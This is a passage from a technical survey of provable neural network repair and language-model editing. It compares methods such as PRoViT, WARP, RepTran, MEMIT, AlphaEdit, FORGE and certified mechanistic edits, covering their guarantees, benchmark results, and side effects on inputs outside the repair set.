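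| 10,000 images, 20 labels | PRoViT, linear program | 0.02% | 31.69% | 52 min |
| 10,000 images, 20 labels | PRoViT, fine-tuning | 3.24% | 36.20% | 66 min |
| 10,000 images, 20 labels | PRoViT, both | 0.74% | 37.76% | 60 min |

Results for a second transformer, DeiT, were similar. Fine-tuning all layers is a weak baseline because it used images from only a few of the network's 1,000 classes, and the network lost almost all its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

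PRoViT raises the scores of the labels in the repair set, so a likely side effect is that the repaired network also gives those labels, such as "traffic light", to foggy pictures of other things. Neither test would detect this, because every image in the generalization test has one of those labels and the drawdown photographs have no fog.

The repair time depends heavily on the number of labels. With 2,000 images spread over 400 labels, the linear program took 42 hours for ViT-L/32, while fine-tuning the last layer took 53 seconds. The linear program had much lower drawdown (0.12% compared with 5.71%) but generalized less (5.43% compared with 11.49%).

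Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers but not older image networks. The evidence is clear for fine-tuning, which lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 78 points and VGG19's by 56 on the 2,000-image task. It is weaker for the linear program, which lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 11 points but VGG19's by only 1. They leave the reason for the difference to future work.

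### WARP: one layer further back

A text classifier often has only two classes, so its last layer has few weights to adjust. In BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, the last layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, while the dense layer before it has 768 × 768 = 589,824. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the dense layer while keeping the last layer fixed. All the attention layers come before the dense layer, so its input for a given sentence is a constant vector v.

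WARP works with the gap, which is the right label's score minus the highest other score. A sentence is correct if its gap is positive. The method has five steps:

1. Measure how strongly the allowed weight changes can move the gap. If the effect is weak, fine-tune the dense layer and the classifier for up to 30 steps on eight other examples, and keep the version with the strongest effect.
2. For each sentence, compute the gradient a of the gap with respect to the allowed changes β. The new gap is then approximately g + a·β, where g is the current one.
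3. Solve a quadratic program for β.
4. Change the weights and compute the true gaps.
5. Stop if every sentence in the repair set has a gap of at least 1. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The quadratic program is

minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to

gᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for each sentence in the repair set,

gⱼ + aⱼ·β ≥ 0.3 for each sentence in the remain set,

with every ξᵢ at least zero. The remain set lists sentences whose answers should not change. The slack variables ξ let a repair sentence miss its target for now, at a price set by λ, and ρ sets the price of large weight changes. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a solver needs only polynomial time.

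WARP does not decouple the network, so the formula in step 2 is only an approximation. Suppose the gap is 2·tanh(w) − 0.5 and w starts at zero. The slope there is 2, so the formula predicts that setting w to 0.75 will raise the gap from −0.5 to 1, but the actual gap is 0.77. Two more rounds raise it to 0.97 and then 0.999. In the tests, WARP needed four to six rounds.

The argument about the number of weights is less convincing than it looks, because by default WARP allows changes in only two directions of the dense layer's output. Each quadratic program therefore has 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknown weight changes, the same as the number of weights in the last layer. The directions can change between rounds, which adds some freedom, but Hsu and colleagues compare WARP only with two kinds of fine-tuning, not with a repair of the last layer.

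### WARP's three guarantees

If the loop stops before its limit of 300 rounds, every sentence in the repair set has a gap of at least 1. This holds despite the approximation because the stopping test uses the true network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will stop. For BERT on one task, the quadratic program had no solution when WARP allowed only one direction of change.

The guarantee for the remain set holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. In two of the four tests, a few of the 800 sentences (2 in one test and 14 in the other) ended with a gap slightly below 0.3, though the model still classified them all correctly.

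The last guarantee is a radius around each repaired sentence. If L is the product of the largest factors by which the dense layer and the classifier can stretch a vector, the label stays the same for every change to v of length at most

gap / (2L).

The proof covers a region of vectors entering the dense layer, not a region of texts. Extending it to texts would require a limit on how far the attention layers can move v when the text changes. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that attention can change arbitrarily fast, so no single limit works for all inputs. Limits do exist within a bounded region, but they grow with sequence length and input size, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

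The certified radii are also small. For DistilBERT on film reviews, Hsu and colleagues measured the distance from each of 1,207 unseen attacked sentences to the nearest repaired sentence. The median distance was 37 times the certified radius, and only five sentences were within 20 times that radius. In random tests around the repaired sentences, the label typically first changed at about 25 times the radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT, so the true safe regions are probably much larger than the proven ones.

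### What WARP costs on other sentences

The tests used two tasks from AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences altered to mislead language models. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. The repair sets had 47 to 108 sentences. WARP and fine-tuning all layers both corrected all of them. LoRA, which here fine-tunes a small addition to the dense layer, corrected 46% to 92%.

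| Task and model | Other answers kept: LoRA | All layers | WARP | Unseen attacks correct: LoRA | All layers | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 97.5% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 56.7% | 50.2% | 69.0% |
| SST-2, BERT | 98.0% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 97.0% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 44.1% |
| RTE, BERT | 99.0% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 47.9% |

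WARP generalized best to unseen attacks, but it classified fewer than half of them correctly on RTE, even though that task has only two possible answers.

The paper calls the measure in the first three columns general accuracy, but the test includes only sentences that the model answered correctly after step 1. WARP therefore caused the model to answer between 7% and 16% of them incorrectly. Step 1 had introduced a few of the errors that WARP corrected, since the original BERT model had been right on 10% of its RTE repair set.

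The remain set prevents much worse damage. Without it, DistilBERT kept only 0.8% of its correct answers on SST-2 and reversed the rest. This still counts as a valid repair, because SST-2 has only two labels and the original model mislabeled every sentence in the repair set, so reversing every answer corrects them all. With 2,400 remain sentences instead of 800, the model kept 95.8% of its correct answers, but its accuracy on unseen attacks fell from 69.0% to 64.3%.

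### A proof for each item on a list

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network along the whole line from a clean image to a foggy one, so their proof covered infinitely many images. PRoViT's repair is provable in a much weaker sense, because its guarantee covers only the listed images and does not extend to a slightly brighter copy of one of them. WARP's guarantee for texts is equally narrow.

Running the network on each item is enough to check such a guarantee. Fine-tuning all layers therefore gave the same guarantee on WARP's repair sets, but without a minimum gap.

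The optimisation still helps find weights that pass the check with little damage elsewhere, as PRoViT's low drawdown shows. But unlike the full linear program, PRoViT's reduced program and WARP's loop cannot prove that a layer has no repair.

One could recover a guarantee for regions by enclosing all the values that a region of inputs can produce at the last layer's input, then repairing the last layer for that whole set, as PREPARED does. The verifier must then compute useful bounds for all the attention layers. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were only about a thousandth the size of ViT-B/16.

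### RepTran: search without a proof

Other methods offer no guarantee, even for the list. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) changes feed-forward layers to correct one image at a time. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues gave a Claude Opus 5.5 agent vision models with planted faults, such as reversed colour channels. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models by editing their weights and left all 21 intact ones alone.

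RepTran, a tool from July 2026, adapts Arachne's search to transformers. It looks for suspicious weights in the feed-forward network of the last block. To rank them, it combines Arachne's gradient and forward-impact scores with a new score based on how much each neuron's activity varies. It then searches for new values by differential evolution, which forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones and keeps those that do better.

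The tests used a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each of the 18 tasks targeted one kind of mistake, such as confusing one class with another. On separate test images, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of these mistakes (the repair rate) and made an average of 1.5% of the correct answers wrong (the break rate). Arachne averaged a repair rate of 17.1% and a break rate of 0.2%.

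Most of this advantage comes from changing more weights. RepTran changed 472 weights and Arachne 11 on average. When a modified Arachne also changed 472 weights, the two tools balanced repairs and breaks about equally well. The break rate is also more harmful than it looks. In a test set of 10,000 images, a break rate of 1.5% would mean more than a hundred new errors, while no repair set had more than 56 mistakes to correct.

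RepTran's developers also compared it with PRoViT. The table shows how PRoViT's averages differ from RepTran's, in percent of RepTran's figures.

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Both | +5% | −20% | +51% |

The two variants that use linear programming took 51% and 90% longer than RepTran, which the developers describe less exactly as RepTran being 51% to 90% faster. The variant that uses linear programming alone also exceeded its 30-minute limit on five of the nine Tiny ImageNet tasks, which its averages leave out. The combined variant was slower than RepTran but better on both other measures.

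To make all the methods change the same weights, RepTran's developers applied PRoViT to the last block's feed-forward network instead of the final classification layer, which Nawas and colleagues designed it to repair. The timeouts therefore don't show how the original would perform on these tasks. The repair rate also measures only generalization to test images, so it doesn't reflect PRoViT's guarantee for every image on the list, which RepTran cannot provide.

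## Guarantees for generative language models compared with model editing

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a repair can require the correct label. A generative language model has no such list of responses and instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the transformer turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden vector h. The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and gives token i the score Wᵢ·h. In greedy decoding, the model appends the token with the highest score and repeats the process.

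### What one can require of a written answer

The easiest requirement to write down concerns a token at a position. After the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" must score at least 0.1 more than "Lyon":

(W_Paris − W_Lyon)·h ≥ 0.1.

For a fixed prompt h is a constant, so this is linear in W, like the constraints for the last layer of a classifier.

A requirement on a whole answer needs a function φ that scores text, such as a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The condition φ(answer) ≤ 0.1 is precise, and anyone can check it for one prompt by generating the answer. Solving for weights that meet it is much harder, because changing one token changes every later h, and φ is usually a neural network too. A proof would also apply only to the classifier's score, which may differ from what readers find toxic.

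People usually want a guarantee that covers all prompts on a subject, such as that the model never explains how to make a certain poison. Specifying this requires a set X of prompts and a set Y of acceptable answers, and nobody has a formula for either. Listing the prompts is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, note that proving a skill has been removed requires a rule a computer can decide, such as whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. People disagree about whether an answer shows a harmful skill, so there may be no such rule for real harms.

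### The origin of model editing

Model editing began with a definition close to that of repair. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) defines an edit as a change to the parameters θ that makes a constraint l(θ) ≤ 0 hold. For a classifier, l is the highest log-probability of any label minus that of the desired label, so it is zero exactly when the desired label has the highest probability. An editor should be reliable (the constraint holds afterwards), local (other predictions stay the same) and efficient.

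Editable Training prepares a network in advance for edits made by gradient descent on l, which stops when the constraint holds or after ten steps. During training, it simulates edits and penalises those that fail or disturb other predictions. On CIFAR-10, all 1,000 separate edits succeeded, each giving one test image a random label. The average drawdown was 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.77 for an ordinarily trained network. Both networks had a test error of 6.3% before editing.

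Training a large language model this way takes too much computation, so in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead trained small networks to edit the model. Their method, MEND, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning on the new answer would use. For a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, this gradient has 100 million entries, but for a single position in the text it is the outer product of two vectors of 10,000 entries. MEND's networks transform those two vectors instead of the full gradient. Training the networks takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

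Mitchell and colleagues added generality as an aim, meaning that an edit to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should also change the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" The training loss encourages this on example rephrasings, but nothing guarantees it for new ones.

### Locate, then edit

Most later editors choose a few layers and compute the weight change directly. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and the second matrix of a feed-forward network as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject. To change a fact, the editor uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the matrix's output at that token. It then changes the matrix W so that k produces v. (From here to the end of the work on editing, W is this inner matrix.)

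Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that the best-known editors solve versions of one problem. Let K₀ contain keys sampled from ordinary text and V₀ = WK₀ the values they produce now. ROME (2022) solves

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v.

MEMIT (2023) handles many edits at once, with keys K and values V, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

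minimise λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK.

Letting λ₁ grow without limit enforces the edits exactly, as ROME does. Letting λ₂ grow without limit instead allows only changes with ΔK₀ = 0, which is the idea of AlphaEdit (2025). Such changes lie in the null space of K₀, so they don't alter the outputs for the sampled keys.

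A matrix with a single row shows the difference. Let W = (1, 0), which maps the key (1, 1) to 1, and suppose we want it to map that key to 3 instead. The sampled keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Method | Value for (1, 1), target 3 | Value for (1, 0), originally 1 | Value for (0, 1), originally 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MEMIT with λ₁ = λ₂ | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| AlphaEdit's limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

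If the sample had contained only (1, 0), all three would have produced Δ = (0, 2). The edit would have succeeded and preserved the value for (1, 0), but it would have changed the value for (0, 1) from 0 to 2.

ROME's problem closely resembles minimal repair of one layer. It has exact linear constraints and minimises change, measured by the effect on sampled keys instead of the size of Δ. The important difference is that Sotoudeh and Thakur constrain the network's output, while ROME constrains an internal vector. Meeting ROME's constraint doesn't guarantee the new answer even for the edited prompt, because gradient descent tested v at one token and the changed matrix acts at every token. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explains that MEMIT also averages the key over several versions of the prompt with different opening words. This average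 may not be the key of any real prompt.

### Edited facts under negation

Researchers usually test an editor by asking the edited model for the new answer and checking that it gives it. In October 2025, Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added questions to which the new answer is wrong. One edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give the same completion for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made the reverse edit, teaching the model that her mother language "is not English", and then asked what it is.

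They made 2,000 edits with each of nine editors. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edit's target word ("English" in the example) after being edited with MEMIT.

| Data set | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

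Only the values in the first column should be high. AlphaEdit's results were similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors collapse on all four data sets, but this is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where the edited models rarely gave the target after "is not". The main results also lack figures for the unedited model, which may handle "not" badly too. The last column is more convincing evidence, because teaching the model that "English" is wrong changed its answer from "French" to "English".

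This failure is likely because a language model processes text from left to right, so its key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit puts the same value there in both cases, and only later computation can distinguish the two questions.

Edits also often failed when the question changed form. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of the edits but labelled only 37.3% of the corresponding statements true.

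### Distracting context and one remedy

An edit can also fail when related text precedes the prompt. For example, after an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the model may revert to "Apple" if the conversation has already mentioned the iPhone. Park and colleagues built a test set of such contexts, called CHED, and counted an edit as successful only if the next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one.

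| Editor, 1,000 edits on Llama 3 8B | No context | Context with a word related to the old answer | Context with the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% |

CoRE is an improvement on MEMIT. When it searches for the value v, it puts the subject, the old answer and the new answer in front of the prompt, and penalises differences between the resulting hidden vectors. This helps with distraction but not with side effects. The unedited model scored 48.1% on facts that should stay the same, and the score fell to about 35% with either editor.

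In model editing, adding contexts to the search is like retraining on counterexamples. Each context enlarges the sample, but the edit may still fail on the next one.

### Thousands of edits in a row

An editor may have to change the same matrix repeatedly as new facts arrive. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on GPT2-XL, the sum of the absolute weights in the edited matrix grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, but changed by at most 0.27% with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's remedy limits each edit to the most important entries of v and preserves over 70% of the model's general abilities.

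*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that editing Llama 3 8B one fact at a time with MEMIT or AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits, while making 10,000 edits in one batch worked. The paper explains the difference with upper bounds on the weights. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if the editor adds earlier keys to the protected set. For a batch, the bound stays constant as long as the keys and the required changes stay bounded.

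The batch solution doesn't require all the edits at once. It has the form Δ = BA⁻¹, with

A = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ) and B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ).

Here rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ is the required change measured from the original matrix W₀ rather than the latest edited one. Each new edit adds one term to A and one to B, so the editor can store these two fixed-size matrices and get the same result as batch editing at every step. The results match exactly for one layer, but only approximately when edits to an early layer change the keys of a later one.

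| Qwen3 8B after sequential editing | New answer given | Given for a rephrased prompt | Unrelated answers preserved | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 edits | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 edits | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| ZsRE, 1,000 edits | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| ZsRE, 10,000 edits | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

The method prevents collapse, but its low scores for unrelated answers are a serious weakness. These scores were already low after 1,000 edits, so a model that remains stable over a sequence of edits hasn't necessarily been edited locally.

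Other groups have reached similar lengths by different means:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the collapse to damage in the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Protecting these directions largely preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits.
- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of two other editors over 20,000 edits to a normalization step, which keeps the updates small and nearly at right angles to one another. Removing the step caused immediate collapse.
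- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit only a sparse set of neurons and report that general test scores held up after 3,000 edits.

Editing results depend heavily on what a test measures. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether edited models use new facts when following instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, its own editor, RoSE, scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40.

### FORGE: exact margins for chosen tokens

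Editors need a new answer to insert, but a toxic sentence has no single correct replacement. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, turn the problem into constraints on individual tokens. Their method, published in October 2026, repairs one prompt at a time:

1. Generate an answer greedily and score each beginning of it with a toxicity classifier φ. Stop at the first one that scores above 0.1.
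2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn. The token whose removal lowers the score most marks the position p to repair.
3. Try the 30 highest-scoring tokens at p and continue the text from each. Sort them by whether the result scores above 0.1. The best-scoring acceptable token is the floor token j, and the best-scoring toxic ones form the list T to suppress.
4. Solve a quadratic program for a change to the output matrix.
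5. Generate the whole answer again. Keep the change only if toxicity has risen by no more than 0.02, and undo it otherwise. Then move on to the next toxic position.

With W again the output matrix, and hₚ the hidden vector at position p, the program in step 4 is

minimise (λ/2)·‖A‖² subject to

(W′ⱼ − W′ₜ)·hₚ ≥ 0.1 for every token t in T,

(W′_c − W′_d)·h_q ≥ 0.1 for every protected position q,

where W′ = W + UA. The matrix U contains the four main directions of W's columns, which leaves only A to solve for. For a model with 50,000 tokens and 1,000 hidden values, this reduces the unknowns from 50 million to 4,000. At a protected position, c is the token that the model chose before and d is a competitor. The protected positions come from the same answer, from earlier repairs and from 50 neutral prompts on topics such as the weather.

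WARP, the earlier method for text classifiers, needed several rounds because its constraints were approximations. FORGE's constraints are exact because nothing non-linear follows the output matrix. They require hₚ to stay fixed, so repairing the output matrix must not change the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, but many smaller language models use one matrix for both.

FORGE can also replace the quadratic program with an editor based on AlphaEdit, which changes feed-forward layers. That version keeps the check in step 5 but does not guarantee margins.

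### What FORGE's certificates cover

Hsu and colleagues state three certificates.

**Toxicity.** In either version, step 5 limits the increase in the toxicity score of the repaired prompt's answer to 0.02 per accepted change. The score isn't guaranteed to fall, and it could rise by 0.3 over the maximum of 15 changes per prompt. A later repair for another prompt changes the matrix again, and step 5 then checks only that prompt's answer.

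Suppression makes the floor token score at least 0.1 more than every token in T at each repaired position, but a token outside T could still score higher. The margin is also small if the model samples tokens at random, as chatbots often do. At the standard temperature of 1, a lead of 0.1 makes the floor token only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely as a toxic token in T.

**Preservation.** At each protected position, the old choice stays at least 0.1 ahead of the competitors in the constraints.

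None of these inequalities applies to a new prompt, because it produces a different hidden vector. As with WARP, the margin allows for small movements of the hidden vector h, but FORGE doesn't compute how far h moves when the wording changes. Hsu and colleagues limit the guarantees to the prompts used in the repair. For GPT-2, only 9 of 42 training prompts needed a repair. Step 5 rejected one of the 17 changes that the solver produced for them.

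### What FORGE achieved on other prompts

The tests used 1,886 other prompts that mention gender. Hsu and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the answers for each group of people and defined bias as the sum of the groups' distances from the overall average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a higher value is worse. LoRA is applied here to the output matrix.

| Model | Bias removed: quadratic program | AlphaEdit version | LoRA | Rise in perplexity: quadratic program | AlphaEdit version | LoRA |
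|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3% | 94.1% | 76.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79.0% | 77.5% | 58.1% | 6.9% | 0.4% | 108.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87.9% | 77.8% | 56.8% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.0% | 99.5% | −7.3% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4% | 98.7% | 20.7% | 11.9% | 10.5% | 187.6% |

The quadratic program also reduced average toxicity by 71% to 90%. This accounts for much of the fall in bias, because if every group's toxicity falls by 70%, the distances between groups also fall by 70%.

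The version without guaranteed margins did better on three of the five models and raised perplexity less on all of them, so the margins don't explain the improvement on unseen prompts. Fine-tuning all layers removed 84% to 97% of the bias but ruined the models, making perplexity at least five times as high. That comparison is partly unfair, because the fine-tuning had no limit on perplexity. When Hsu and colleagues stopped it early on GPT-2, it removed 82.6% of the bias and raised perplexity by 22.9%. This was more bias than the quadratic program removed, but about three times the increase in perplexity.

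### Proving that an edit removed a skill

*Certified Mechanistic Edits*, also from October 2026, proves what an edit does to every input in a region. A network has one output for skill A and another for skill B, and a positive output means that the skill is active. An edit removes A over a region R if

g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R,

where g is the edited network. It preserves B if B's output keeps the right sign throughout B's regions. The edit may switch off chosen neurons, set weights to zero or steer the network by adding a fixed vector to its hidden values. The logic solver Z3 acts as the verifier. Repeating the proof on larger and larger regions gives a certified radius, the distance by which the region can grow before the proof fails.

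Uddin and colleagues prove claims about a transformer that hold for all token sequences and for a small ball around their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Checking each sequence separately took too long, so they let each position hold any weighted mixture of the token embeddings. Because these mixtures include every real token, a proof for the mixtures also covers every sequence.

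The transformer in this proof has vectors of 8 numbers, two attention heads and sequences of six tokens, and it uses simple thresholds in place of softmax. Switching off one head and three neurons removed skill A up to a radius of 0.0156 and preserved skill B up to 0.0125. B's radius had been 0.0344, so the edit made B more fragile. The solver soon failed as models grew, running out of time after 300 seconds on one with vectors of 12 numbers and a single head.

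Z3 can't handle softmax exactly, so Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation for a standard transformer with two layers, four heads and 64-dimensional vectors. The edit blocks attention at a chosen position. The proof allows 448 embedding values to vary, about nine times as many as the exact method could handle.

| Claim | Proved up to radius | Attack succeeds at radius |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
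| Skill B preserved, first region | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B preserved, second region | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The certified balls in embedding space are too small to contain the embedding of a different text. Replacing one token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal. Only the exact proofs cover every token sequence.

The effect on B also depends on the kind of edit. In a small ReLU network where the two skills used separate neurons, switching off A's neurons left B's certified radius at 0.0996. Steering reduced it to 0.0908 at a moderate strength and 0.0656 at a higher one. In the small transformer, no strength of steering both removed A and preserved B.

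After a skill is removed, the forbidden part of the input may still affect A's output. The solver can bound this effect by using two copies of the network, as in fairness verification. The effect fell to exactly zero in the transformer, but only from 63 to 10 in a network with entangled skills, even though the proof of removal succeeded there.

### Why passing every test isn't proof

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite, deterministic test of inputs and outputs can certify removal over a continuous region. The proof uses the same spike that the grid of test inputs missed in the small network at the start:

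1. Take a network that really has lost the skill, and record the inputs that the tester tries before approving it.
2. These inputs are finite in number, so there is a gap between their first coordinates. Choose a point c in the gap and a width w small enough that the interval from c − w to c + w contains none of them.
3. Add β·(ReLU(x₁ − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − c) + ReLU(x₁ − c − w)) to the output for skill A. This is zero outside the interval and rises to βw at c.
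4. Make β large enough that the output becomes positive near c.

Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. The tester sees the same outputs as before, so they choose the same inputs and approve the new network too, even though it still has the skill.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect the weights, such as the solver, or testers that choose inputs at random in response to earlier answers. But uniform random testing has a similar weakness. If the skill survives in a fraction δ of the region, m random inputs all miss it with probability at least 1 − mδ.

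Such pockets also arise in ordinary training. In 160 small networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three edits that passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, but for each, the solver found an input where the skill survived. Each pocket filled less than 0.00015% of the input space. They found none in another 160 networks with two or three inputs.

There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so a tester could in principle try them all, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. This exception makes no practical difference, because there are 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens and any real test leaves almost all of them untried.

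### Editing and provable repair side by side

| | Model editing | FORGE, quadratic program | Certified Mechanistic Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None for the model's answer | Token margins and a toxicity check for repaired prompts | Skill absent or preserved on every input in a region |
| Largest model | Over 10 billion parameters (MEND) | 3 billion parameters | Two layers, vectors of 64 numbers |
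| Generalization | 49% to 85% of rephrased prompts after 10,000 edits | 71% to 90% less toxicity on other prompts | Proved within the region, unknown outside it |
| Cost elsewhere | Many unrelated answers change | Perplexity rises by 6% to 20% | Skill B's radius fell from 0.034 to 0.013 in the small transformer |

The editing figures for generalization come from the batch-equivalent method on Qwen3 8B.

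FORGE scales to models with billions of parameters because its proof treats everything before the output matrix as a constant. ProGrad repairs Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 at a similar scale for the same reason. Both methods cover only listed inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* must track a whole region through every layer, which limits it to tiny models.

FORGE could in principle cover a region by using PREPARED's approach of enclosing everything that can reach the last layer. For a text generator, the verifier would have to repeat this after every token, because each possible token leads to a different continuation. The enclosure would also have to be tight enough for a single repair to work on all of it.

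## What repair does to inputs outside the specification

A proof of repair covers only the specified inputs. Most methods keep the weight change small to try to limit changes in behaviour on other inputs, but this works only up to a point.

### Small changes in weights and in outputs

In the small network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair for the points 0.5 and 1.5 uses s = 0.6, t = 1.133 and r = 0, a total weight change of 1.733. It moves the output at x = 2 from −1 to 0.067, although neither demand concerns that point. Setting s = 0.6, t = 0.6 and r = 0.8 meets the same demands with a larger weight change but moves no output by more than 0.8. No repair can have a smaller maximum output change, because y(1.5) has to rise from −1 to at least −0.2.

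| Decoupled repair | Total weight change | Largest output change | Average output change, x from 0 to 2 | Jump at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | 1.733 | 1.067 | 0.55 | 1.133 |
| Smallest largest output change | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

The second repair has a smaller maximum change than the first and the same average change, but it is worse at the jump. Which repair changes the network's behaviour least therefore depends on the measure.

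Fu and Li argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that the size of a weight change may be a poor measure of how much the network's function changes. For each of a set of ordinary images, they recorded the largest change in any class's output, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.955 after removing 100 watermarks with the smallest possible weight change, and 0.000 after removing them with REASSURE's patches.

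A repair that changes a network's outputs less can still lower its accuracy more. In an AlexNet test with 50 photographs, retraining changed the outputs by 0.50 on average and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, while REASSURE changed them by 0.008 and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

### How far an output can move

In a decoupled network, the output at any input changes by exactly J·Δ, the Jacobian times the weight changes. For a single output, this gives the bound

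|change in output| ≤ (largest entry of J, ignoring signs) × (total weight change).

The entry of J for a weight from unit i to unit k is hᵢ·gₖ, where hᵢ is the value of unit i, one of the features entering the changed layer, and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with unit k. Repair can therefore have large side effects when the features are large or when the later layers make the output sensitive to the changed units.

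At x = 2 in the small network, J is (−2, 2, 1), so the bound for the 1.733 repair is 2 × 1.733 = 3.47. The output actually rises by 1.07, because s lowers it by 1.2 while t raises it by 2.27. The bound does not account for this cancellation, which is common when many weights change.

A classifier is guaranteed to keep its answer if each score moves by less than half the gap between the top two scores, but a bound this loose will often exceed that. A single known input doesn't need a bound, since running the repaired network gives the exact answer. A bound is more useful for a whole region, but it must use the largest features and slopes in that region. In an ordinary network, it must also allow for units switching on or off. REGLO's side-effect bound has the same weakness.

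The formula is most informative where J is zero. J is zero below x = 1 because unit b is off there, so changing t or r in the decoupled network has no effect on those inputs.

### Why locality and generalization conflict

The same formula explains how a repair can help inputs that nobody listed. Suppose a repair changes only the output layer and has to raise one score by δ at an input with features h. The change with the smallest Euclidean length is δ·h/‖h‖². At another input, with features h′, it raises the same score by

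δ·(h·h′)/‖h‖².

In the small network, raising y(1.5) by 0.2 in this way raises y(2) by 0.28 and y(0.5) by 0.06. ReLU features are never negative, so this kind of repair never lowers the score. The score rises most where the features are large and similar to h.

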